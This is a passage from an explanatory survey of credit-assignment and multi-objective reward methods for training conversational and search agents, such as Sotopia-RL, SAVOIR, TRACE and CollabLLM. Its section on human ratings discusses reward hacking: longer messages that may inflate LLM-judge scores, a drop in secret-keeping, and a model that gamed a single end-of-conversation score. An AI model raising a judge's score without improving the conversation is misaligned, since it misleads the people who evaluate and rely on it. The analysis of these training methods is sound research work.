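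The low ratings for real people are harder to dismiss. The people in CANDOR mostly enjoyed their conversations, yet raters seldom chose the replies they had given. One of these replies was "All right." Short acknowledgments may keep a conversation going without looking impressive on their own. The crowd workers' ratings therefore measure something different from the survey score that the methods are meant to divide. Testing whether the trained systems improve that score would require people to hold whole conversations with them and answer the same survey question.

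Both studies train Llama 2 to maximize the reward of a single reply, without adding the rewards of later turns, so the guarantee that any division preserves the best policies doesn't apply. If an apology and a later offer both contribute to a conversation's score but the reward model credits only the offer, training won't reinforce the apology.

### Does a language model find causes?

In one CANDOR conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The transcript-only version of LLM-GELI gave this question a neutral or slightly positive reward, perhaps because asking questions usually shows interest. The version with voice, gaze and face gave it a clearly negative reward. The paper suggests the listener's reaction may have shown discomfort.

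This explanation is plausible, and the additional information could well make the credit more accurate. But a reaction to a question doesn't show how much the question changed the final score. The listener might already have been uncomfortable, or might have forgotten the moment by the time of the survey. Measuring the effect would require knowing what score the same person would have given without the question.

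The language model also receives the score before it assigns the points. If the score is low, it has to attribute that to the utterances, even if the listener was just tired. Giving it the same transcript with a false score would test how much this matters. If it then produced an equally convincing division, the explanation would depend more on the score than on the transcript. According to the paper, small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the rewards significantly, which shouldn't happen if the model were measuring a fixed quantity.

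The division can still be useful. The score doesn't determine how credit should be divided, so a language model chooses a division using what it has learned from human writing about what people like and dislike. That is probably a better guess than equal credit. It is likely to be least reliable where a person's reaction is unusual, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the model may misjudge unfamiliar cultures and settings. Sotopia-RL, a method for training agents in SOTOPIA, also relies on a language model's judgment of single turns.

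### When the right answer is known

Predictions are more useful for assigning credit when there is something definite to predict. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents, with up to 60 searches and other tool calls per attempt. Because the correct answer was available during training, a frozen copy of the original model could calculate after each call how probable that answer was, given everything the agent had found so far.

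TRACE measures the remaining gap *d* as the negative of the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, plus a small constant. The basic credit for a call is

log(d before / d after)

A call that halves the gap, say from 0.2 to 0.1, gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02. As in RUDDER, the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added, so an agent can't raise the total by adding pointless searches. In the version used for training, a call also gets some credit for progress in the next two calls, since a search may find only a link to the document that contains the evidence. TRACE adds this credit to GRPO's usual credit for the final answer.

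On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, TRACE raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 7.2% to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. TRACE also beat GRPO on three other benchmarks at both sizes. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, but all of them favored TRACE, so the gain is unlikely to be only luck.

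Turn-level credit worked best as a supplement to the reward for the final answer. Giving it too much weight lowered the smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 31.1%, and sharing credit over too many later calls lowered it to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. A change in the predicted answer is only an estimate of progress, so training also relies on the final reward, which is based on actual success.

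Tao and colleagues note that their measure may not suit an assistant when nobody has fully specified the user's preferences. A conversation with a customer has no correct final sentence whose probability a model could track. One could instead track the probability of a high rating, but this requires a model that can predict ratings, and in the CANDOR experiments RUDDER's predictor did worse than always guessing the average score.

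## How can a conversation be rewarded when success has several dimensions?

A single score mixes different kinds of success. A customer might give 6 out of 10 to a rude system that paid the refund, or to a kind one that refused it. Dividing the 6 among the turns can't separate the tone from the refund. The alternative is to score each kind separately and then combine the scores. Much of the research on this uses SOTOPIA, a test environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023).

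### Private goals and seven scores

In SOTOPIA, two agents role-play characters who each have a private goal. In one scenario, a chair is for sale at $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. The agents take turns speaking, gesturing or acting until one leaves or they reach 20 turns. A judge, usually a language model, then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | High scores go to agents that | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
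|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | achieve their private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | gain money or goods | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | improve the relationship | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | act naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | learn something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | break no norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | keep their character's secret | 0.22 |

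The last column is for characters played by language models. GPT-4 judged goals fairly well but secrets poorly. When it disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score.

### How Sotopia-RL rewards an utterance

Sotopia-RL, the method that Yu, Qi and colleagues introduced in *SOTOPIA-RL* (2025), turns these scores into rewards for single utterances. GPT-4o first played both sides in 100 scenarios. It then read each finished conversation and rated how much each utterance had contributed to the speaker's goal, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant one. The reward for utterance *t* is

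r_t = G · A_t

where G is the conversation's goal score and A_t is the rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose three utterances have ratings of 3, 1 and 0. If the conversation scored 9, their rewards are 9, 3 and 0. If it scored 2, they are 2, 0.67 and 0, so the most helpful utterance of a failed conversation earns less than a minor one in a successful conversation. The rewards don't have to add up to the final score, as they do in LLM-GELI.

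This formula is better at finding helpful turns than harmful ones. An utterance that ruins a negotiation gets a reward near zero, but so does everything else in that conversation. Relationship scores cause another problem because they can be negative. Taken literally, the formula would give the lowest reward to the friendliest utterance in a conversation that ended badly. This probably happened rarely, since the relationship scores of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were positive on average.

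GPT-4o rated the utterances for relationship and knowledge in the same way. Yu and colleagues then rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1,

(r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

and averaged the three. The lowest and highest values have to come from many conversations, because within a single conversation the final score would cancel out.

These labels depend on how the conversation ended, so they can't be computed while it is still going on. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an utterance's label from the dialogue up to that point. With enough data, its predictions average out chance variation in the partner's behavior. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It was then trained with GRPO, which compares the reward model's scores for 16 of the policy's replies to the same dialogue. The replies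 can be compared from the same point without restarting the conversation, because the reward model's scores stand in for the rest of it. Training does not add the rewards of later turns, so any credit for a reply's long-term effects has to come from GPT-4o's ratings.

### What the utterance ratings added

The table shows average goal scores on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge and the imitation-trained model as the partner.

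| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Uniform credit | 5.61 |
| Whole score to one utterance | 6.64 |
| Proportional shares of the score | 6.74 |
| Independent ratings, goal only | 7.21 |
| Independent ratings, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Independent ratings, knowledge only | 6.93 |
| Independent ratings, all three | 7.81 |

Uniform credit did much worse than no further training, which is surprising because it should be right on average. Conversations from 100 scenarios are probably too few to average out the noise. It is also unclear how uniform credit was assigned, since the paper describes it once as giving every utterance the full score and once as giving each an equal share. Equal shares would favor short conversations.

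Training improved on the imitation model only when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before rating each utterance. The model trained on those ratings scored 7.81. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what came next, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below the imitation model. On 20 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four people, who agreed somewhat better with one another. So the ratings look plausible to people, but neither GPT-4o nor the people could observe what a different reply would have led to. *SAVOIR* (2026) tries to estimate this with Shapley values.

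Whether combining dimensions helped is less clear. Yu and colleagues suggest that a combined reward is less noisy and harder to overfit. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, which removes at least two thirds of the gain over the goal-only reward, although they write that the choice of weights has little impact. Doubling the weight of the goal gave the lowest score. In another test, they left the imitation model unchanged and used each reward model only to pick the best of several candidate replies. The three-dimension reward model raised the goal score from 6.76 to 6.85, while the one trained on proportional shares raised it to 7.20. If the combined reward were simply a better measure of a good reply, it should have done well in this test too.

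### Do people agree that the conversations improved?

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues conclude that there was none, citing gains with five different partners, five different judges and human raters, but the human ratings support only part of this conclusion.

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Difference |
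|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Independent ratings, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Independent ratings, all three | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) introduced the earlier method in the first row, in which a model imitates GPT-4 and then learns from its own best conversations. Replacing that method with utterance ratings raised the two scores by 0.37 and 0.39. Adding relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09.

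The human test was small, with 28 conversations per method and two raters for each. If scores typically vary by about 2 points between conversations, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5. The test therefore can't distinguish a gain of 0.09 from one of 0.60, so it doesn't settle whether the added dimensions help. The paper reports that GPT-4o's scores correlated more closely with people's for the final model (0.87) than for the goal-only one (0.75). But a high correlation doesn't rule out inflated scores, because a judge who rated every conversation two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

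All five judges gave the final model higher goal scores than the goal-only model, so the result is not peculiar to GPT-4o. But the judges are all language models and may share a bias, possibly towards longer messages. The imitation model wrote 37 words per utterance, the goal-only model 52 and the final model 77, whereas people in Zhou and colleagues' study used about 17. Longer messages leave room for more offers and reassurance, which may help the speaker or may only raise the judge's score. *SOTOPIA-π* had already found that language-model judges overestimate models trained specifically for social interaction.

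The gains also depend on the partner. With GPT-4o as the partner, the final model scored 7.39 and the imitation model 5.91, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the scores were 6.71 and 6.54. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) retrained Sotopia-RL and tested it on all 90 scenarios. Sotopia-RL scored 7.19 and imitation 6.19 when the partner was the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but with GPT-5.5 as the partner, Sotopia-RL scored lower than imitation, 6.49 against 6.87. Because *SocialRL* was testing a competing method, it may have tuned Sotopia-RL less carefully than the original paper did. Still, some of what the model learned may work only on partners that are easy to persuade.

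The clearest warning is the drop in secret-keeping, a dimension that the reward left out. Its average score on the full set of scenarios fell from −0.06 with the goal-only reward to −0.61 with all three dimensions. Zhou and colleagues note that revealing a secret can build trust, so a reward for better relationships may encourage it. Overall, the evidence suggests that rating utterances in hindsight brought a real improvement, but "no reward hacking" is too strong a claim.

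Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, encountered reward hacking more directly. They trained a model on SOTOPIA with one combined score at the end of each conversation, using GPT-5 as the judge. Without safeguards, training failed easily, partly because bad turns got credit when the conversation ended well. They therefore had GPT-5 check every turn for problems such as unnatural language and repetition, and set that turn's reward to zero if it failed the check. The resulting model scored higher than Sotopia-RL's model when each was paired with the same partner. However, GPT-5 judged this comparison as well as supplying the training rewards.

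### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Sotopia-RL's average is a weighted sum, the most common way to combine rewards. Suppose a company can choose among three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on both dimensions.

| Policy | Goal | Relationship | Weighted sum with weight *w* on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w |
| Warm | 1 | 9 | 9 − 8w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The balanced policy beats the pushy one only if *w* is below 0.375, and beats the warm one only if *w* is above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced policy, even though it is Pareto optimal, meaning no other option is better on one dimension without being worse on another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the problem geometrically. If the options are points on a graph, maximizing a weighted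 sum is like moving a straight line inward until it touches a point, and the line never reaches a point in a dent.

The Tchebycheff method instead ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from the best available score on each dimension, here 9 and 9. With equal weights, the pushy and warm policies each fall 8 points short on one dimension, while the balanced policy falls only 5 short on both, so it wins. This isn't always an advantage in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the methods on a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Weighted sums with 11 different sets of weights failed to cover the dented part of the curve, but the Tchebycheff method also left large gaps. *Harmony Harness* (2026) points out that the choice of method matters only if the objectives conflict. In one of its experiments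 on software agents, a single candidate was best on both objectives.

The weighted sum also has a good defense. If the company used the pushy policy for a random half of its customers and the warm one for the rest, the averages would be 5 and 5, better than the balanced policy's 4 and 4. The balanced policy is preferable only if every conversation has to be tolerable, though the higher averages don't help a customer who gets the pushy policy. In SOTOPIA the dimensions conflict less than in this example, since training on relationships alone raised the goal score as much as training on goals did. Choosing the weights is probably the more pressing problem there.

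### How normalizing changes the weights

Dimensions with the same weight can still count unequally if their rewards have different ranges. For example, if the goal rewards in a data set run from 0 to 10 and the relationship rewards from 0 to 2, the goal rewards can have more influence on which of two replies a system chooses.

| | Goal | Relationship | Average before rescaling | Average after rescaling each to 0–1 |
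|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Reply B | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.70 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking because it makes one relationship point worth five goal points. If one utterance elsewhere in the data set has a relationship reward of −5, the relationship range becomes 7 points wide. A's average then rises to 0.73 while B's stays at 0.70, so A ranks higher again even though neither reply has changed.

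Sotopia-RL normalizes by the observed range, so its nominally equal weights depend on its data. *ALSO* (2026), which also trains SOTOPIA agents, divides by the full range of each scale. All seven SOTOPIA scales are 10 points wide, so this ranks agents exactly as the plain average of the raw scores does. The dimensions still don't have equal influence in practice. Models' scores for secrets and social rules usually stay close to zero, so these two dimensions have little effect on the average, though they nominally count for two sevenths of it.

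GRPO normalizes again when it compares attempts, and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide how much better one attempt is than another. With two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 if the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns one reward. They are the same if the second earns both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. It then normalizes over the whole batch to keep the updates from growing as designers add rewards.

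Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. Over five training runs on tool use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format more often with GDPO. *APE* (2026) adopted GDPO for image generation, where a model scores several aspects of each picture. Neither paper tested it on conversations, where normalizing each dimension separately could help or hurt. If one reply in eight leaks a secret, GDPO gives that reply an advantage of about −2.5 on that dimension, so a rare but serious mistake stands out. But if eight replies differ in their relationship scores only because the judge is slightly inconsistent, GDPO enlarges those differences until they count as much as real differences in goal scores.

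Weights can also fail because some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers to math problems and for staying under a length limit. The model first learned to be brief, and halving the weight on length had little effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer could similarly reward a customer service system for friendliness only when its information is correct, since friendly phrases are much easier to learn than solutions.

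### Rewards from written criteria

Broad dimensions such as "relationship" leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. A rubric replaces them with specific written criteria, such as whether the reply states the refund deadline. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted results. Checking a math problem against a known answer is the special case with only one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

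SocialRL, Wang and colleagues' own method, scores each turn against a new rubric. A language model proposes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions, including progress toward the goal, handling of the other person's feelings and consistency with the conversation so far. Each dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the utterance passes. The final turn also gets a reward for the outcome. SocialRL trains with PPO, whose critic lets an early turn get credit for what it makes possible later, a mechanism Sotopia-RL lacks.

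Averaged over four partners, SocialRL raised the share of goals that Qwen2.5-7B achieved from 42.3% to 52.3%, compared with 48.6% for the retrained Sotopia-RL. The rubrics don't explain the whole gain, because using GRPO instead of PPO with the same rewards lowered the share by 9.9 percentage points with GPT-5.5 as the partner. On 497 turns, the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the average ratings of three people. This is encouraging, but it again measures whether a turn looks good rather than what it caused.

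A rubric also weights each dimension implicitly, by how many criteria it devotes to it. If three criteria concern politeness and one concerns the refund, and all four count equally, politeness makes up three quarters of the reward. SocialRL avoids this by averaging within each dimension first, but the dimensions still need weights.

### Who should set the weights?

In SocialRL, the language model that writes the rubric also sets the weights. Its instructions favor rapport early in a conversation, the goal in the middle and a balance at the end. No dimension may receive more than half the weight. The weights can therefore vary with the situation, but they depend on the judgment of the model and of whoever wrote its instructions about what matters.

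Which system looks better can depend on that judgment. On the hard scenarios against GPT-5.5, a SocialRL model scored 5.94 for its goal and 0.26 for the relationship, while an imitation-trained model scored 5.11 and 2.30. By these scores, the SocialRL model is the better choice only if a goal point is worth at least about 2.5 relationship points. The two models started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

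Yu and colleagues suggest adapting the weights to the setting, with more weight on relationships in therapy and on knowledge in tutoring. But people in the same setting can want different things. Suppose one customer puts 90% of the weight on getting the refund and 10% on the relationship, and another does the opposite. The pushy policy in the earlier example then scores 8.2 for the first customer and 1.8 for the second, and the warm policy scores the reverse. Averaging the customers' weights gives 50% each, which makes the two policies look equally good, even though each suits only one customer. Giving each customer the policy that suits them would score 8.2 for each. *SURF* (2026) describes this as a reason to train a family of policies that cover different trade-offs. The system would then have to find out which kind of customer it is talking to, which is part of the hidden state.

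The two sides of a conversation may also have conflicting goals. In the chair scenario, no price meets both goals, and the seller's reward depends on the buyer's interests mainly through the relationship score. A company that sets the reward weights for its own sales system can make the customer's interests count as little as it likes.

Some standards don't fit into a weighted sum, because a sum lets success on one dimension offset failure on another. Sotopia-RL's overall average on the full set of scenarios rose from 3.80 to 3.94 when it added relationship and knowledge to the reward, even though the model gave away more secrets. A designer who considers that unacceptable could withhold the other rewards whenever a secret leaks, as Liu and colleagues did with length and correctness. This would depend on the judge noticing the leak, and GPT-4 agreed least with people about secrets.

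## Can a turn's credit be measured by replaying the conversation differently?

A judge that rates the turns of a finished conversation doesn't see what a different reply would have led to. *Counterfactual credit* is the difference in outcome between a reply and an alternative, estimated by restarting the conversation just before the reply and trying both. If a customer stays in 7 of 10 continuations after an apology and in 4 of 10 after a quotation from the returns policy, the apology's estimated credit is +0.3 relative to the quotation. This method needs no theory of what makes a good reply, but it only works if the conversation can restart from the same point.

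### Replaying a mathematical solution

Mathematical text meets this requirement almost perfectly. To return to the fourth line of a solution, a program gives the language model the problem and the first four lines and has it write the rest again. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to grade the steps of solutions without human graders. For each step, a model wrote eight continuations and a program counted how many reached the known answer. The step's "soft" grade is the share that did, and its "hard" grade is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

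They trained their reward model on the hard grades, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. Hard grades are lenient enough that a step from which only one continuation in ten succeeds still gets a 1 in 57% of cases. Even so, training with a reward for each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step grades account for about 2 points of each gain.

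These grades measure how promising a solution is after a step, which is different from what the step contributed. An empty remark that follows a brilliant insight gets the same high grade as the insight. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, correct for this by running fresh rollouts from both sides of each step:

credit of a step = average result after the step − average result before it

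This method is temporal-difference credit with rollouts in place of a critic. No opponent or customer acts between the points just before and just after the turn, so the difference doesn't include anyone else's luck or skill. The estimate is right on average with any number of rollouts, but it is noisy. With eight rollouts from each point and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.25.

Kazemnejad and colleagues show one solution with a single decisive step, after which the model always found the answer. On a sample of competition problems, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. PPO's critic often misjudged that chance and was barely better than guessing at ranking alternative next steps, which may be why GRPO loses so little by not having a critic. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO. It reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third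 of the time, even though the extra rollouts usually slowed each round of training.

The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. In the experiments with household tasks, shopping and search described earlier, sampling new continuations from fixed points did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and about as well with the larger one.

### A simulated person in place of a real one

Giving a language model the first four messages of a conversation doesn't bring back the customer who wrote some of them, so researchers replace the customer with a user simulator, a language model told whom to play and what that person wants. A program can stop the simulator after the fourth message, try a reply, then go back and try another. Comparing the outcomes measures how the reply affects the simulator, but the result may not hold for people. Zhang classes credit from simulated worlds as a proxy unless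 someone has checked it against real interventions.

Even with a perfect simulator, replaying one reply at a time doesn't determine how to divide credit between replies that work together. The angry customer in the earlier example gave a score of 8 for an apology and an offer together, and 2 for anything less. Removing either one lowers the score by 6 points, so removing one reply at a time would assign a total of 12 points of credit for a gain of 6.

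The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, utterances are added to the conversation one at a time, in every possible order. An utterance's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the conversation's value when it joins those already there. *SAVOIR*, which applies this method to SOTOPIA, gives an example with a conversation of three utterances. The table covers the second one.

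| Order of joining | Already present | Value that utterance 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | Nothing | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Nothing | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 |

The six numbers add up to 5.4, so the Shapley value is 0.9. The utterance adds less when others are already present because they have already achieved part of what it would have. The Shapley values of all the utterances always add up to the value of the full conversation minus the value of an empty one. Two utterances that contribute equally get equal credit, and one that never changes anything gets zero. These guarantees only cover how credit is divided, so the Shapley values can still be wrong if the values of the partial conversations are wrong.

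### How SAVOIR estimates the values

To value a subset of an agent's utterances, SAVOIR deletes the agent's other utterances and the partner's responses to them. Two language models then continue from what remains until the conversation ends. SAVOIR does this twice for each subset and scores the results on goal, relationship and knowledge, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

An agent's eight utterances have 256 possible subsets. SAVOIR samples 98 of them, which takes 196 simulated continuations. The paper gives these figures for 16 utterances, but its formula yields them for eight. A weighted regression then estimates each utterance's contribution, so that the contributions in each sampled subset add up as closely as possible to that subset's value. Subsets with one or seven utterances get 20 times the weight of those with four, because they most directly show the effect of adding or removing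 a single utterance.

In one example, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The estimated value is 5.0 with none of Mia's utterances and 8.0 with all four.

| Mia's utterance | Estimated contribution | Rescaled to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Says that she really needs to win the game | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Promises to help with the speech in return | 0.8 | 4.17 |
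| Offers to finish in five minutes and write an outline | 1.5 | 10 |
| Closes the deal | 0.3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.0, as they should. A reward model learns to predict the rescaled numbers, and GRPO then trains the policy with that model, much as in Sotopia-RL. Only the labels require simulations, so the simulations don't slow down policy training.

Two of these steps are questionable. Deleting utterances produces conversations that nobody would have. If only Mia's third utterance remains, she opens with "How about this", and Benjamin's answer may refer to a promise that has been deleted. A language model's continuation of such a text may have little to do with how the original conversation could have gone. The model playing Mia may also make the deleted promise again, so that the promise seems less important than it was. Deletion also compares an utterance with silence, while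 a system in conversation has to choose between replies. An apology can be much better than nothing and still be the wrong choice if an offer would have worked better.

The rescaling discards useful information because it always gives the lowest contribution in a conversation 0 and the highest 10. Mia's closing line helped a little but gets 0, the same score as an utterance that wrecks a negotiation. If all four utterances had done harm, the least harmful would have received 10. GRPO compares replies to the same dialogue, which cancels out a shift in their scores only if it is constant. This shift varies with what else the speaker said in the conversation that supplied the label.

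### Did Shapley values improve the agent?

The SAVOIR paper compares four versions on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner.

| Source of the credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL, rerun for the comparison | 6.68 |
| Simulated value of each utterance on its own | 6.89 |
| Shapley values without simulated continuations | 6.96 |
| Shapley values with simulated continuations | 7.18 |

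The last score is 7.5% above the first, but the first comes from the SAVOIR team's own rerun of Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues originally reported 7.17. They apparently used the same partner, since their score for all 90 scenarios, 8.31, matches the one the SAVOIR paper lists for Sotopia-RL with GPT-4o. Another of their tests with GPT-4o gave 7.39. SAVOIR has no meaningful advantage over those figures. A rerun under equal conditions is normally the fairer comparison, but this one scored half a point lower than the original. That difference needs an explanation, and the SAVOIR paper mentions only that both methods had the same limits on computing power.

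The third row of the table is also puzzling, because that version replaces the value of every subset with the final result of the whole conversation. If all subsets have the same value, adding an utterance never changes the value, so good and bad utterances get the same Shapley value. Yet this version supposedly scored 0.28 higher than the rerun. Either the description leaves something out, or differences of this size can arise without better credit assignment. About 0.2 of the full method's 0.5-point lead also depends on the choice of weights, since it scored 6.98 with equal weights on the three dimensions.

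Five experts also compared the two systems on the hard scenarios. They rated SAVOIR's responses 4.06 out of 5 for how strategic they were, and Sotopia-RL's 3.41. They found SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. This is better evidence than the goal scores because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. But the instructions reserved the top rating for responses that combined several tactics, such as anchoring and timing, and raters could recognize those tactics whether or not they worked on the other person.

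The results also depend on the simulated partner. SAVOIR's model scored 6.64 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, about 5.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 5.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. More capable partners are evidently harder to persuade, and credit learned from one partner may not apply to another.

### Planning while the goal is hidden

In work on helping people, the closest equivalent of AlphaZero's search is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). It uses an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share the same reward but only the person knows the goal. The person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person has in mind. Each correct change to a block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1, whichever player makes it.

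AlphaZero's search can't run in this game because it requires knowing what the other player will do and what each action is worth, and both depend on the hidden house. AssistanceZero therefore adds two outputs to AlphaZero's network, one giving probabilities for the type of block that belongs in each place and the other for the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to simulate the next few steps. As in AlphaZero, the network learns to match the search's choices and to predict later rewards. Because the training program assigns the house, it can also train the network's block predictions against the correct answer.

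The table shows results with a simulated human builder on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra help in training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO failed even though rewards arrived at every step, so delay was not the main obstacle. An assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks at first, so it learns to do nothing. It also shares its reward with the human builder, whose successes and mistakes add noise. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It learns to predict the goal by training on the correct answers, and it learns to act by planning. After training, it did just as well without search, so the benefit came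 from the training targets and not from search during play. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, was far weaker without search.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their simulated human with unusual care. In ten minutes, models trained only to earn rewards built nearly the whole house, while real people built 80% of it. A model that only imitated people built 41%, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with search, much as Cicero did in Diplomacy, built 75% and still predicted people's actions fairly well. This required only 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

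They then tested the assistant with real players. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation and with a human expert. Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections, removing the remaining wrong blocks after a player broke one or two.

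So an assistant can learn from a simulated person and then help real people whose goal it can't see. Conversation is harder than house-building because a customer's trust and patience change in response to what the system writes, while the planned house stays the same. In house-building, the training program can also check every block against the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots, in which one language model plays a person with a written task and another, which is also given the task, judges the finished conversation. They leave building it to future work.

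### Looking a few messages ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply simulated continuations to chatbots without search or deletions. To score a reply, they let the conversation run on for up to two more turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user, three times over, and average the results. The reward for each continuation is

task success + engagement − length penalty

A program or a language model measures task success against a reference answer, a judge rates engagement from 0 to 1, and the penalty grows with the amount of text up to a maximum of 1. Comparing the rewards of two replies to the same message gives a counterfactual estimate of which is better. One version of the training uses this comparison directly, in pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Each comparison is noisy because each reply has only three continuations. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success,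 the difference between the two replies' average success rates has a standard error of about 0.41.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to help with documents, code and mathematics. One version solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model instructed to be proactive. Against the same baseline, accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and similarity to the reference document rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on the BLEU scale. In a further comparison on documents, rewards that looked one to three turns ahead worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, including one built from the same components. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between benefit and cost.

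A study then tested the system with 201 people, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model and 15.6% faster than those with the proactive instructions, which led that model to ask unnecessary questions. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while CollabLLM's rose. However, one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

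This shows that training with simulated users can benefit real ones. It doesn't show that the look-ahead was responsible, because the study with real users didn't include an assistant trained on immediate rewards. That comparison used only simulated users. Wu and colleagues describe their reward as causal, in contrast to methods that learn from finished conversations. That description fits the simulator, where they change the reply and observe what follows, but for real people the effect of changing a reply is still a prediction.

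*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) replays conversations to teach an assistant to predict users' reactions. The assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user would reply, and revises the draft if it expects dissatisfaction. The user sees only the last version. After the conversation, the training program asks the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft, and the assistant learns from these counterfactual replies. The method doesn't divide credit among turns, since GRPO still gives each conversation a single score for task success and user effort.

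| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with ordinary replies | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and revisions, without training on user replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Drafts and revisions, with training on user replies | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

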